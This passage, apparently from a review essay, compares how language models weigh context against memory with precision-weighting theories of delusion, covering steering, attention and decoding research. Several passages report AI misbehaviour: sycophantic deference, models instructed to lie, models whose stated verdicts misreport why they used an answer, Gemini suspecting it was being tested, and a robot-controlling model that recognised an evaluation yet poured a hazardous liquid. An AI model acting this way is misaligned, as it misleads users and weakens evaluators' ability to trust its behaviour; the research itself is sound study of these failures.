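To test whether activity inside a model causes a choice or only accompanies it, researchers change that activity while the model runs. They switch off an attention head, block attention to one word, or copy in activity from a run on a slightly different prompt, then check whether the answer changes.

### Heads that switch sides

The first candidates were single attention heads. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified one head that promoted a model's memorised answer and another that promoted the answer in the prompt. Multiplying the first head's output by −0.7 changed 86 percent of the memorised answers to the one in the prompt.

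In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how such answers form in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1,200 attention heads. They gave it false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. Information about the question first reached the last token. In later layers, "memory heads" retrieved the stored capital while "context heads" copied the false one. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the use of memory from 50 to 94 percent on average, and removing memory heads raised the use of context from 50 to 89 percent.

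The division broke down when the false information came in a different form. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a coherent false paragraph. In a small Gemma model, they picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer after the single sentence. After the paragraph, removing two of those four lowered that probability. Removing one of the heads raised it by 13 percentage points after the sentence but lowered it by 17 after the paragraph.

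Combining interventions also had unpredictable effects. With the false paragraph, removing the most useful head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3 to 12 percent, and removing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but removing the top ten raised it only to 14 percent. Li, Chen and Tong explain that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so changing one head can change what another does. A head that promotes memory after one prompt and the context after another therefore can't be a fixed weight on either.

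### One direction for context or memory

A more promising candidate is a *direction*, a pattern of activity spread across the whole list of numbers. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions preceded by a false statement and an instruction to either ignore the context or use only the context. They then swapped activity between runs that differed only in the instruction. Swapping the attention output in layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch the answer. The answers appeared only around layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

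The researchers then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried this choice. If h is the model's state and u is a direction of length one, their intervention is

new h = h − (u · h)u + c × u

The intervention replaces the state's value along u with a value c, which was 6 for answers from the context and −6 for answers from memory. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, setting c produced both the right context answer and the right memory answer for 83 percent of questions. Written instructions did so for 95 percent. The same direction scored 73 percent in the ordinary Llama assistant, which had never been trained on the task. It failed completely in the untuned base model unless the prompt included examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

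This direction comes closer to precision than any head does, because the same setting works for many different facts. But the instructions told the model which source to use, and the context was equally false under both instructions. The experiment therefore shows that Llama can discount its context when told to, but not whether it uses the same direction when a source merely looks doubtful.

Later work supports the basic finding. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction by comparing a model's activity on a question alone with its activity when a false passage came first. Steering along this direction moved answers further than steering along Minder's did in all 16 comparisons, across four models and two datasets. The steering also improved the models' use of retrieved documents, long conversations and written rules.

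Lou and colleagues also varied the amount of context, which helps show whether the direction behaves like a weight. The table shows the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave each kind of answer.

| Amount of context | Memory answers, unsteered | Memory answers, steered to memory | Context answers, unsteered | Context answers, steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 57% | 49% | 56% |
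| 2 | 31% | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 54% | 62% | 62% |
| 8 | 17% | 48% | 74% | 75% |

A weight multiplies the evidence, so changing it should matter more when there is more evidence. Steering towards memory did add more with the most context (31 points) than with the least (23 points), but the effect of steering towards the context shrank from 6 points to 1 as the context grew. The pattern is the same in log-odds. The direction clearly influences the choice of source, but it doesn't act like a simple multiplier on the evidence.

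Steering may not work equally well in both directions. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that making a model copy from its context is easier than making it recall from memory. Qwen3-8B showed this asymmetry in Lou's main test, where steering added 19 points towards the context and 8 towards memory. Llama showed the reverse, with 6 points towards the context and 23 towards memory.

*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) applied Minder's method to six models that accept images, using pictures that conflicted with what the models knew. A learned direction raised the share of questions with both answers right from 14.7 to 37.7 percent, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9 percent. The researchers claim only that training can find such a control, not that the models already had one. Their caution is sensible, because a direction can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use it.

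### Following a supplied answer through the layers

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis traced how a particular piece of evidence changes an answer, which the findings above don't show. They used the arithmetic problems on which they had measured prior weights, and gave Llama-3.1-8B a message containing the wrong answer it was most likely to give by itself. That wrong answer was the model's leading answer on 48 percent of problems before the message and 98 percent after it.

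The message worked mainly by promoting the number it contained. The largest improvement in that number's rank among all possible tokens was more than a thousandfold, while the right answer's rank changed by a factor of about two. On a logarithmic scale, promotion was nine times larger than suppression. This fits their behavioural law, in which evidence affects only the answer it supports.

To find out at which layer the number reaches the answer, Kawada and Kellis replaced the model's activity at one layer with activity from a run with a different number in the message. In early layers, this affected the answer most when done at the number's position, and in late layers when done at the position where the model was about to write. The two effects were equal 79 percent of the way through Llama's layers and 81 percent of the way through Qwen3-8B's. This is consistent with Minder's experiment,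 in which answers also appeared late, and with Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that answers from memory and answers from context separate clearly only in the second half of a network.

The model's own preference persists while this happens. When the researchers blocked attention to the shown number in layers 20 to 28, that number's probability fell to about a quarter of its previous value, close to its level without any message. Blocking attention to random words in the question had almost no effect. Evidence and prior seem to remain partly separate until late in the network, so either could be weighted there.

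The exact figures depend on the task. The researchers found the Llama handoff in 108 problems they had selected because the model's behaviour differed between conditions. When the answer was a long structured expression, blocking attention to the original message removed only 2.5 percent of the message's effect in Llama, because the model could read the answer from copies later in the text.

Llama didn't copy every number it saw. When the message attributed the number to an unrelated problem, acceptance fell from 86 to 33 percent. That distinction is sensible, but it concerns the number's relevance. The researchers measured sensitivity to reliability with a last-digit check. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so a calculator that reports 138 has to be wrong.

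A simple readout of the model's activity could distinguish numbers that passed this check from numbers that failed it, with 84 percent accuracy in Llama and 75 percent in Gemma-4-E4B. Strengthening the signal for a pass raised Gemma's acceptance of the shown number from 37 to 53 percent, but made almost no difference in Llama at any layer. Llama represented the quality of the evidence at least as clearly as Gemma did, but this information had little effect on its answer.

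The same gap appeared in behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B correctly rejected 99 percent of invalid solutions to logic puzzles when asked to check them. But when the researchers asked it to solve the puzzles and supplied those solutions, it adopted every one it had rejected. So a model may be able to recognise an unreliable source and still not discount it.

### A prior that fades as context builds up

There is one prior that models do seem to adjust sensibly. When a model has little to go on, a reasonable guess at the next word is a common one. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's final layer encodes how common each token is in training text. A quantity λ measures how far the model's state points along it, and the prediction takes the form

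probability ∝ (frequency in training text)^λ × fit with the context

Suppose "the" is 400 times as common as "painting". With a λ of 1, frequency favours "the" by 400 to 1. With a λ of 0.5 it favours "the" by 20 to 1, and with a λ of zero it has no effect.

Liu and colleagues measured λ at each token of 200 Wikipedia passages. It was high at the start, fell quickly and then levelled off. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, so length alone didn't lower it. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and fell again as the second article continued. λ generally settled at lower values in larger models.

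This resembles healthy weighting. A vague general expectation should matter most when there is little specific evidence, and again when the topic changes and the earlier evidence no longer applies.

However, λ describes how much word frequency shows in the final prediction, which is different from the prior weight in the log-odds formula. An ideal observer's prior weight stays at one, but its prior still loses influence as evidence accumulates, so a λ below one needn't be an error. The experiment varied how informative the text was, but not whether it was true. A coherent false article would probably lower λ as much as a true one.

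Changing λ affects what a model writes. Llama-3.2-3B solved 87.7 percent of the school maths problems in a set, and reducing λ to 65 percent of its normal value eliminated 14 percent of its errors. In one problem, the unmodified model left the host of a party out of its count because it ranked a comma above the word "invited". With λ reduced, "invited" ranked first and the answer was right. The evidence from other models is weaker. All nine that the researchers tested improved at their best setting, but only two improved significantly, and choosing the best of several settings tends to produce some improvement by chance.

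### What training teaches a model to trust

A model can learn to predict text by storing facts in its weights or by reading them from the context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that if useful information is usually in the context, training puts less pressure on the model to store it.

Researchers trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the context window, which is how much text a model can see at once. Scores on questions without supporting documents rose as the window grew to about 2,000 tokens, then fell. These models are tiny by current standards, so the best window for a large model could be very different.

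In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions. They paired each question with eight documents and varied how many were about the right subject. After training, models that had seen more relevant documents did better when given documents that supported the right answer, but worse when given none. Documents that supported a wrong answer also misled them more.

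Training on relevant documents also meant that more of the change in the model occurred in attention and less in the feed-forward networks. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training only one of the two at a time. Models with only their feed-forward networks trained did better without documents and were more resistant to misleading ones. Models with only their attention trained used supporting documents better but were easier to mislead.

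This training could make a model easier to mislead for two reasons. The model may have learned that documents are reliable, which would be a fair conclusion if they were reliable in training. Or it may have stored less knowledge, and so have a weaker prior against a false document. The lower scores without documents suggest that the second reason contributes. An ideal observer with a weak prior would also follow the document more often, so the result doesn't show that training lowered the prior weight.

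Post-training can make a model more or less likely to answer from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on false statements about facts. The share of remembered answers rose by 21 percentage points on average in Ministral-3's instruction-tuned models, but fell by 5 points in its reasoning models and by 13 in Qwen3's post-trained models.

Rewarding a model is one way that training could make it trust a source without any evidence that the source is reliable. Guo and colleagues showed this in a small transformer with 800 artificial questions and two sources of hints. They first trained it to raise an option's log-odds by 1 when the strong source hinted at that option, and to leave them unchanged when the hint came from the weak source, whose hints contained no information. They then gave the model the same reward for choosing the hinted answer,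 whichever source gave the hint, and penalised it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

In theory, the best response to this reward raises the hinted option's log-odds by the reward divided by the penalty's strength. Here that is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which multiplies the odds by about five for both sources. After training, the model followed hints from the weak source but still responded more to the strong one.

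Rewarding hints also changed the model's answers to questions without hints, although this stage of training included none. The full effect of a hint after training is therefore

initial effect + change with the hint − change without the hint

If training adds 1.67 to the log-odds of an option when the weak source suggests it, and 0.5 when no source does, a later test comparing the two conditions will show a hint effect of only 1.17. A researcher who sees only the finished model will treat the altered unhinted answer as the model's prior.

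Qwen and Gemma also followed uninformative hints, but Guo and colleagues don't claim that reward caused this, because they lacked the training records needed to check.

### Is attention precision weighting?

The word "attention" invites the comparison, because predictive coding already explains human attention through precision. According to the review *Predictive Coding* (2021), models with precision weights reproduce the results of standard attention experiments on people. In a transformer, attention is a calculation. Each earlier token has a value v and a score s, which measures how well it matches what the current token needs. A head computes

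output = (e^s₁ × v₁ + e^s₂ × v₂ + …) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

Replacing each e^s with a precision turns this into the formula for averaging a belief with an observation. If the values are 20 and 30, with scores of 1.39 and 0, the e^s terms are 4 and 1 and the output is 22, as in the thermometer example.

*Robust Filter Attention* (2025) links attention to precision weighting most directly. It treats earlier tokens as noisy measurements of the current state and derives a form of attention that weights them by precision. The derivation treats related measurements as independent, so it counts the information they share more than once and overstates the total precision. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work for the broader claim that standard attention is precision weighting. In that interpretation, the softmax temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates on the highest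 scores, acts as a single precision for everything.

The argument against this starts from the same mathematics. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) matches each step of a transformer layer to a step of the Kalman filter, the method behind the learning-rate formula. The filter passes on both an estimate and its precision (22 and 5 in the thermometer example), but attention passes on only the estimate. The layer then adds that estimate at full strength, without scaling it by its precision, so one token can produce the same output as fifty tokens that agree.

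This might help explain why the open models in the coin-toss experiments didn't seem to store how much evidence they had seen, although nobody has tested the connection. Transformers could still have an estimate of precision, because training can produce quantities that the design doesn't provide for, such as Llama's signal that a number has failed a check.

A more serious objection is that attention scores may measure only relevance. *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* describes attention as working out which parts of the input belong together, and discusses a link between this and precision. But a text can be highly relevant and completely unreliable, like the joke about glue, which closely matched a question about cheese sliding off pizza.

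Blocking attention to a supplied number removed most of the number's influence in Llama. This shows that attention carries the evidence, but not that it weights the evidence by reliability. A researcher could test this by changing only the stated accuracy of a source and measuring attention to its suggestion. If attention is precision weighting, attention to the suggestion should fall as the stated accuracy falls, and holding that attention constant should stop the change in accuracy from affecting the model's answers. The test would need a model whose answers change with stated accuracy, and those of the Gemma model in Guo's study barely did.

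## What does the comparison with delusion leave unexplained?

A model that repeats a document's claim may only be doing what the prompt asked, but a precision weighting account treats the answer as a revised belief. If a passage gives London as the capital of France, a student asked what the passage says should write "London", even if they still believe the capital is Paris.

### Following instructions

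*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this by changing only the instruction. Five models answered 100 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. One prompt told the model to use only the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer. The "no instruction" column comes from a larger set of 450 questions.

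| Model | No instruction | Use only the document | Use your own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 100% | 71% |

With no instruction, most of the models behaved almost as if the prompt had told them to use the document. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini could resist the same kind of sentence when told to, so they usually defer even though they can use what they know. Jeripity Venkata calls Gemini's deference "a policy choice, not an architectural constraint". For the same model and the same facts, a researcher would get a very low prior weight by fitting it to the second column and a much higher one by fitting it to the third.

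The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of telling the models to use their own knowledge, because the warning about errors also gave them a reason to trust the document less. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a passage kept much of its influence even when models were warned not to rely on it. This suggests that most of the effect here came from the instruction to use their own knowledge, although Guo and colleagues tested far smaller models.

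Obedience can't explain why Llama and DeepSeek so often gave the document's answer after the prompt told them not to. Ignorance explains some of it, since DeepSeek could answer only 40 percent of the larger set correctly without a document. But even on the third of questions with the most famous subjects, DeepSeek followed the false sentence 39 percent of the time and Llama 27 percent. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicting text does little harm unless the task requires a lot of knowledge. Jeripity Venkata reports that in that study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89 to 34 percent when a highly plausible document contradicted it.

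### What would separate obedience from belief?

A researcher can keep the instruction the same and change something that should affect a model only if it is weighing evidence, or only if it is trying to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) made both kinds of change with four recent models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They added a claim supporting a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly.

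The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. They also followed experts, reference works and tool results more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in some runs that the user would see the answer and in others that only a private grader would. Both prompts said the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally either way. A separate check showed that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on it, so they probably hadn't overlooked this part of the prompt.

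In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues also set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to giving in to users. The models then changed their answers less often for credible sources too, even when those sources were right, while their general performance hardly changed. Deferring to a user and learning from a reference work thus seem to depend on some of the same weights.

These results count against a simple wish for approval, but they don't rule out a habit of adopting whatever answer the prompt suggests, since a habit needn't depend on who is watching. Guo and colleagues trained a habit like this into a small model.

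Another approach is to ask the model about its answer later, without the instruction that produced it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructed models to give false answers, then showed them the same questions and answers in a fresh context. On one set of questions, two models gave these false answers belief scores of about 0.05, so they had followed the instruction without coming to rate the answers as true. In another part of the study, answers that the researchers had not flagged as deceptive scored about 0.8.

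This method can't test knowledge conflict without a change, because a fresh context removes the document along with the instruction, and a belief that rested on the document would disappear too. The researcher should keep the document, remove the instruction and ask about something that follows from the disputed fact. For example, if the document says that a museum has moved, the researcher can ask for directions to the museum and check whether they lead to the new location. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach by measuring what models do with tools as well as what they say they believe.

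A model's internal activity might also help show whether it believes its context or only obeys it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had models adopt personas with the worldviews of other periods, and examined internal signals that normally distinguish true statements from false ones. The signals moved only part of the way towards the persona's views. If documents have the same effect, the choice between belief and obedience may be too simple.

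### Checks that models don't use

Kawada and Kellis found a different problem. Models adopted answers they were able to reject. Their clearest test used logic puzzles in which the model has to set a list of variables to true or false to satisfy every condition, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking a proposed one is easy because one failed condition is enough to reject it.

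In separate tasks, each model solved the puzzle alone, judged whether a proposed solution was valid, and solved the puzzle with the same proposal supplied by a user or a tool. When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90 percent of the invalid solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73 percent. Yet when solving the puzzle, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the solutions they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, adopted all of them.

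A model that calls everything invalid would also get a perfect score on invalid solutions. This was a problem when models had to reply with one word, since ten of them did no better than chance once the researchers included valid solutions. But when the researchers asked about individual conditions, eleven models scored between 67 and 100 percent on a measure that counts valid and invalid cases equally, so most of them clearly had some ability to check.

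The gap also appeared in physics and biology problems, where models adopted between 42 and 99 percent of the wrong answers they had rejected. A correct rejection measurably lowered adoption in only one kind of problem, a DNA task in which the model could check the answer letter by letter.

A rejection in one run doesn't show that the model made the same check in another run. On the science problems, models usually wrote very little before answering, so they may never have looked for the error. A model can also have the relevant information without using it, as Llama-3.1-8B did with the last-digit check.

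In a further experiment, Llama adopted a wrong number from the prompt in 28 of 60 arithmetic problems. When the researchers replaced its internal state with the state from a run that had not adopted the number, adoption fell to zero. Replacing only the part of the state that they could translate into words changed no answers, although those words included "incorrectly" and "instead". Replacing only the rest also reduced adoption to zero.

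Llama's stated verdicts changed with its answers. Before answering, it called the number correct in 58 of the 60 problems. After the full replacement had changed its answers, it called the number incorrect in all 60. Its verdicts were therefore a poor guide to why it had used or rejected the number. However, the split between the two parts of the state depends on how the state is divided. With another method, both parts accounted for much of the effect.

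### Is this a second factor?

The two-factor theory, in which one fault suggests a false belief and another stops the person from rejecting it, seems to fit the logic puzzles well. In the puzzles, the message suggests the wrong answer, and the model fails to apply a check that would exclude it. A low prior weight can't be the main explanation, because a model that rarely solves the puzzles unaided, such as Ministral-3B, which solved 2.6 percent of them, has little prior support for the right answer.

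Precision theorists could reply that the check is another source of evidence, to which the model gives a weight of zero. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes it in this way. The check contributes

effect of check on log-odds = weight on check × log-odds that the answer is valid

If a check gives 99 to 1 odds that an answer is wrong, weighting the check at one divides the odds of adopting the answer by 99, and weighting it at zero leaves them unchanged.

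In arithmetic, this description is more than new wording, because the weight was usually above zero. When a user proposed the number, the weight ranged from 0.23 to 0.57 across the nine models. At those weights, the check in the example would divide the odds by between 3 and 14. Some of this underweighting may be reasonable, since a model's check can repeat knowledge that its prior already includes. In the logic puzzles, though, better checking did not measurably reduce adoption, which looks more like a missing step than a weak signal.

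The arithmetic results favour a fault of weighting, and the logic results favour something closer to a second factor. But Coltheart and colleagues' explanation of the second factor doesn't fit these models, which evaluated the answers well when asked to.

The models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments may also have adopted a supplied answer out of obedience, without any view about whether it was true. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes reasoning of this kind from a test with a faulty calculator. Gemini's reasoning noted that the prompt said to use the calculator and didn't say to get the right answer if the tool was broken. It also included the line "you stick to the tool because it might be a 'special' calculator". Asking the models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments to bet on the answer afterwards, with a penalty for being wrong, would help to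 settle whether they were only obeying.

### Suspecting a test

Gemini's reasoning about the calculator also included a guess that later software might require the faulty results. A model can reject good evidence by reasoning soundly from a wrong guess of this kind.

Suppose a model with an old knowledge cutoff starts with a 20 percent chance that the year is 2025, a 60 percent chance that it is 2024 and the user is honest, and a 20 percent chance that it is 2024 and the user is testing or tricking it. The user then supplies articles dated 2025. An honest user in 2024 could not have them, so the other two possibilities rise to 50 percent each. A hundred more articles would make no difference, because a determined trickster would supply those too. If the model had started with 10 percent for 2025 and 30 percent for a test or trick, it would now give the test or trick a 75 percent chance.

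The model follows Bayes' rule, but a researcher would measure an evidence shift of zero after the first article and might conclude that the model ignores evidence. The error is in the probability it gave to a trick, or in its assumption that the date was probably still 2024. This is closer to Maher's proposal, in which a person reasons normally about an abnormal experience, than to the precision theories that replaced it.

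The explanation fits much of what happened to Karpathy. Gemini 3 looked for signs of forgery but changed its position after a search, which makes sense if it treated articles from a user as forgeable and search results as not. If it had treated its whole environment as suspect, it should have rejected the search results too, as Gemini did with another user.

There is also evidence that Gemini 3 was prone to this kind of suspicion. Google DeepMind found several transcripts in which an early version recognised that it was in an artificial setting, and at least one training example in which it suspected it was being tested. When a training task seemed contradictory or impossible, its reasoning sometimes became emotional, and one passage read "My trust in reality is fading". A model that has met many artificial tasks in training has some reason to expect another, but that expectation becomes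 unreliable once the model is serving real users, as does an outdated belief about the date.

Suspicion of this kind isn't limited to Gemini. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), most of the models tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. The researchers had in fact simulated these services, but all the models except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

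But a suspicious model doesn't always act on its suspicion. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In runs with visible reasoning, it found signs that a model suspected an evaluation in 19 percent of hazardous tasks with a single reply and 6 percent of those with continuing control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs where it showed suspicion and 39 percent of the others, but *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, a model recognised a simulated test and considered that the right behaviour might be to refuse, but it decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid and did so.

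Gemini 3 also edited Alice Blair's nonfiction normally while treating it as fiction. A model can therefore be faithful to its context without treating it as true, which is a problem for any study that infers belief from faithfulness.

Suspicion is at least as flexible an explanation as precision, since a researcher can propose it after any refusal to believe. To test it, a researcher would need to estimate how likely the model thinks a trick is before it sees the evidence, then predict how much the evidence will change its belief. The model's written reasoning could help with the estimate, but Llama's verdicts are a reason not to rely on that reasoning alone. Nobody seems to have run this test on Gemini's date error.

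### What a model lacks

A language model has no stream of sensations between messages, so experiences like the stranger's cough in the canonical account can't build up over weeks into a feeling that the world has changed. Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that a model that learns about outside events only from text has reports of them but no firsthand experience. Its problem is closer to judging testimony than to judging what it sees. The comparison therefore helps more to explain why a false belief survives contrary evidence than how a delusion starts.

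A person with a delusion may hold it for years, but whatever a model accepted in a conversation is gone when the conversation ends, unless the software saves notes and adds them to the next prompt. Gemini's date error returned in new conversations because the same weights produced it again. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers often infer a model's belief in one context and assume that it holds in a similar one. That assumption is usually safe for a patient, but for a model a change of wording can be enough to make it false.

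Delusions also occur in a social setting, and people can lose friends or jobs because of them. Researchers test models with knowledge conflicts about capitals, sums and film directors. Nothing in the precision formula would lead a model that gave a wrong drug dose to go on to believe that pharmacists were plotting against it. Models also have no known equivalent of a patient's distress, or of the relief that an explanation may bring.

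Finally, researchers measure confidence differently in models and in people. Guo and colleagues ran each question hundreds of times and counted the answers. A model that chooses one option in 80 percent of runs may defend it without any doubt each time, whereas a person who is 80 percent sure has one uncertain belief. Also, 500 runs of one model are not like 500 patients, because the runs don't show how much one reasoner differs from another.

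### Symptoms that sustain each other

Some comparisons between models and mental illness don't depend on precision. Lee and colleagues' study of psychopathology in language models uses *network theory*, which treats a disorder as a set of symptoms that cause one another. Guilt can lead to a depressed mood, the mood to hopelessness, and the hopelessness to more guilt. This loop can continue after its original cause has gone.

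The researchers looked for such loops in twelve open models. They trained a tool to find patterns of internal activity that matched twelve symptoms of depression and mania, then had each model answer 30 questions about those symptoms in each of 50 rounds. When answering a question, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 questions but not to that one. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers artificially strengthened one symptom. Related symptoms became stronger too, and many stayed strong after the researchers stopped.

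The researchers also activated symptoms singly or together and then instructed the model to respond normally. The instruction worked less well against several symptoms at once, even after they accounted for the strength of the activity. Larger models generally followed the instruction better, but the extra resistance from combined symptoms grew with model size. Most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters showed the reverse.

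A network account explains a belief's resistance to correction by the other beliefs that restore it, whereas a precision account explains it by the belief's weight relative to the evidence. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by planting the same false belief with equal confidence, either alone or with several claims that support it, and then correcting only that belief. If the network account is right, the belief should return more often when it was planted with supporting claims.

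A simpler possible explanation for the results is that models tend to continue a text consistently. In the repeated questions, the 29 visible answers could keep the symptoms going, much as Gemma's own earlier answer kept it from giving a different one. Lee and colleagues reply that consistency should make a single symptom harder to correct than a mixture, because the mixture is less coherent. That is doubtful when the symptoms belong together, since guilt, low mood and low self-esteem form a very coherent character. The study also covered depression and mania rather than delusions, and tested instructions to change behaviour rather than evidence against a belief.

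### A shared formula without a shared mechanism

A defender of the comparison can accept most of these differences, because the same equation can describe physically different systems, such as a swinging pendulum and some electrical circuits. Wu makes a related point that Bayes' rule can be a standard for reasoning even if no reasoner consciously calculates with it. Shapira and colleagues use the rule in this way, to assess whether a change of answer was justified rather than to describe how the model produced it.

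This is a good reply as far as measurement is concerned. Without any theory of dopamine, Kawada and Kellis's law predicted how accurate a source had to be in cases they had left out of the fit. But if patients and models share only the formula, then evidence about brain chemistry can't support a claim about models, and successfully correcting a model is no reason to expect a similar treatment to help a patient.

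A formula's weights also have to stay the same across the cases it predicts. The pendulum equation works because the string's length stays the same from one measurement to the next. GPT-5.5 always followed a false document under one instruction but followed it 6 percent of the time under another, so a weight measured under one instruction can't predict its answers under another. A usable version of the theory would have to include the task in the formula or limit its predictions to prompts like those used to measure the weight.

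## What does the theory imply for fixing the balance?

Precision weighting suggests that a simple fix for a model that ignores its context is to give the evidence in that context more weight. Engineers can do this without retraining the model by changing how software turns the model's probabilities into words.

### Turning up the context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding* (CAD). For each token, the software runs the model once with the context and once without it, then combines the two results:

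new probability ∝ p(y | context)^(1 + α) / p(y)^α

Here p(y) is the probability of token y without the context, and α sets the strength of the adjustment, with zero meaning no change. A positive α further raises the probability of tokens that the context made more likely.

If the model follows Bayes' rule, its log-odds with the context are the prior log-odds plus the evidence log-odds. CAD multiplies that sum by 1 + α and subtracts α times the prior, which leaves

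final log-odds = prior log-odds + (1 + α) × evidence log-odds

The prior weight stays at one, and the evidence shift is multiplied by 1 + α. If a reasoner is 80 percent sure of an answer and a source that is right 90 percent of the time disagrees, the reasoner should end up 31 percent sure of the original answer. With an α of 0.5 that falls to 13 percent, and with an α of 1 to about 5 percent, even if the source is wrong this time. An α of 1 has the same effect as counting the source's statement twice, which is the error patients make, according to the circular inference theory.

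The result is stranger for a model whose prior weight is already below one. If w is the model's own prior weight, CAD changes it to

new prior weight = 1 − (1 + α)(1 − w)

With an α of 1, CAD changes a prior weight w of 0.4 to −0.2. Because the new weight is negative, a model that starts out surer of an answer ends up less sure of it. If the evidence shift is otherwise normal, a model that starts 80 percent sure ends at 0.9 percent, and one that starts 99 percent sure ends at 0.5 percent. Nobody seems to have measured prior weights under CAD, but at the same α, the weights of 0.20 to 0.65 that Kawada and Kellis found in arithmetic would become −0.60 to 0.30.

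Only an α of −1 restores a low prior weight to one, and that value removes the context altogether. A system could instead use separate multipliers for the log-odds with and without the context. For a model with a prior weight of 0.4 and an evidence shift of 7 that should be 2.2, the multipliers would be about 0.31 with the context and 0.87 without it. So far this has only been worked out algebraically, and it would need new measurements for each kind of question, since the same model can have very different weights in arithmetic and logic.

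Shi and colleagues tested CAD on documents in which a random name replaced the right answer, and scored a model as correct if it repeated that name. CAD raised the score of LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta, from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. In another test, the prompt asked for a quotation ending in "early" and began it with "Better late than". CAD produced "early" where ordinary decoding produced "never". These tests measure faithfulness to the context, which is the right goal for summarising an article or following an instruction, but they can't show whether CAD helps when the document might be false.

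### Letting disagreement set the strength

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found in *AdaCAD* that CAD also often favours irrelevant tokens when the document and the model agree. Suppose the context raises the probability of the right answer from 60 to 90 percent and that of an irrelevant token from 0.01 to 2 percent. With an α of 1, the right answer scores 0.9²/0.6, or 1.35, and the irrelevant token scores 0.02²/0.0001, or 4. The irrelevant token scores higher because its probability grew by a larger factor.

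Their method, AdaCAD, sets α separately for each token from the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the model's predictions with and without the context. It averages the two sets of probabilities, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and largest when they share no tokens. In the 80 percent example, α is about 0.13, and confidence in the original answer falls to 25 percent instead of 31.

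The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3 8B. On the altered documents, an answer counts as correct if it repeats the planted error.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered documents | 47.8 | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 85.7 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Average of six tests | 60.4 | 49.1 | 62.5 |

Across all the models and tests, AdaCAD scored 14.2 points higher than CAD but only 2.4 points higher than ordinary decoding, so most of its advantage over CAD comes from avoiding CAD's drop below ordinary decoding.

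AdaCAD's α depends on how far the context has already moved the model, so if a model overrates a source, AdaCAD amplifies that source more. This weakness doesn't show in the average scores. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a later method, CoCoA, which also considers how much the context changes the model's uncertainty and whether it produces one clear favourite, though a convincing falsehood can produce a clear favourite too.

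### The same question with four contexts

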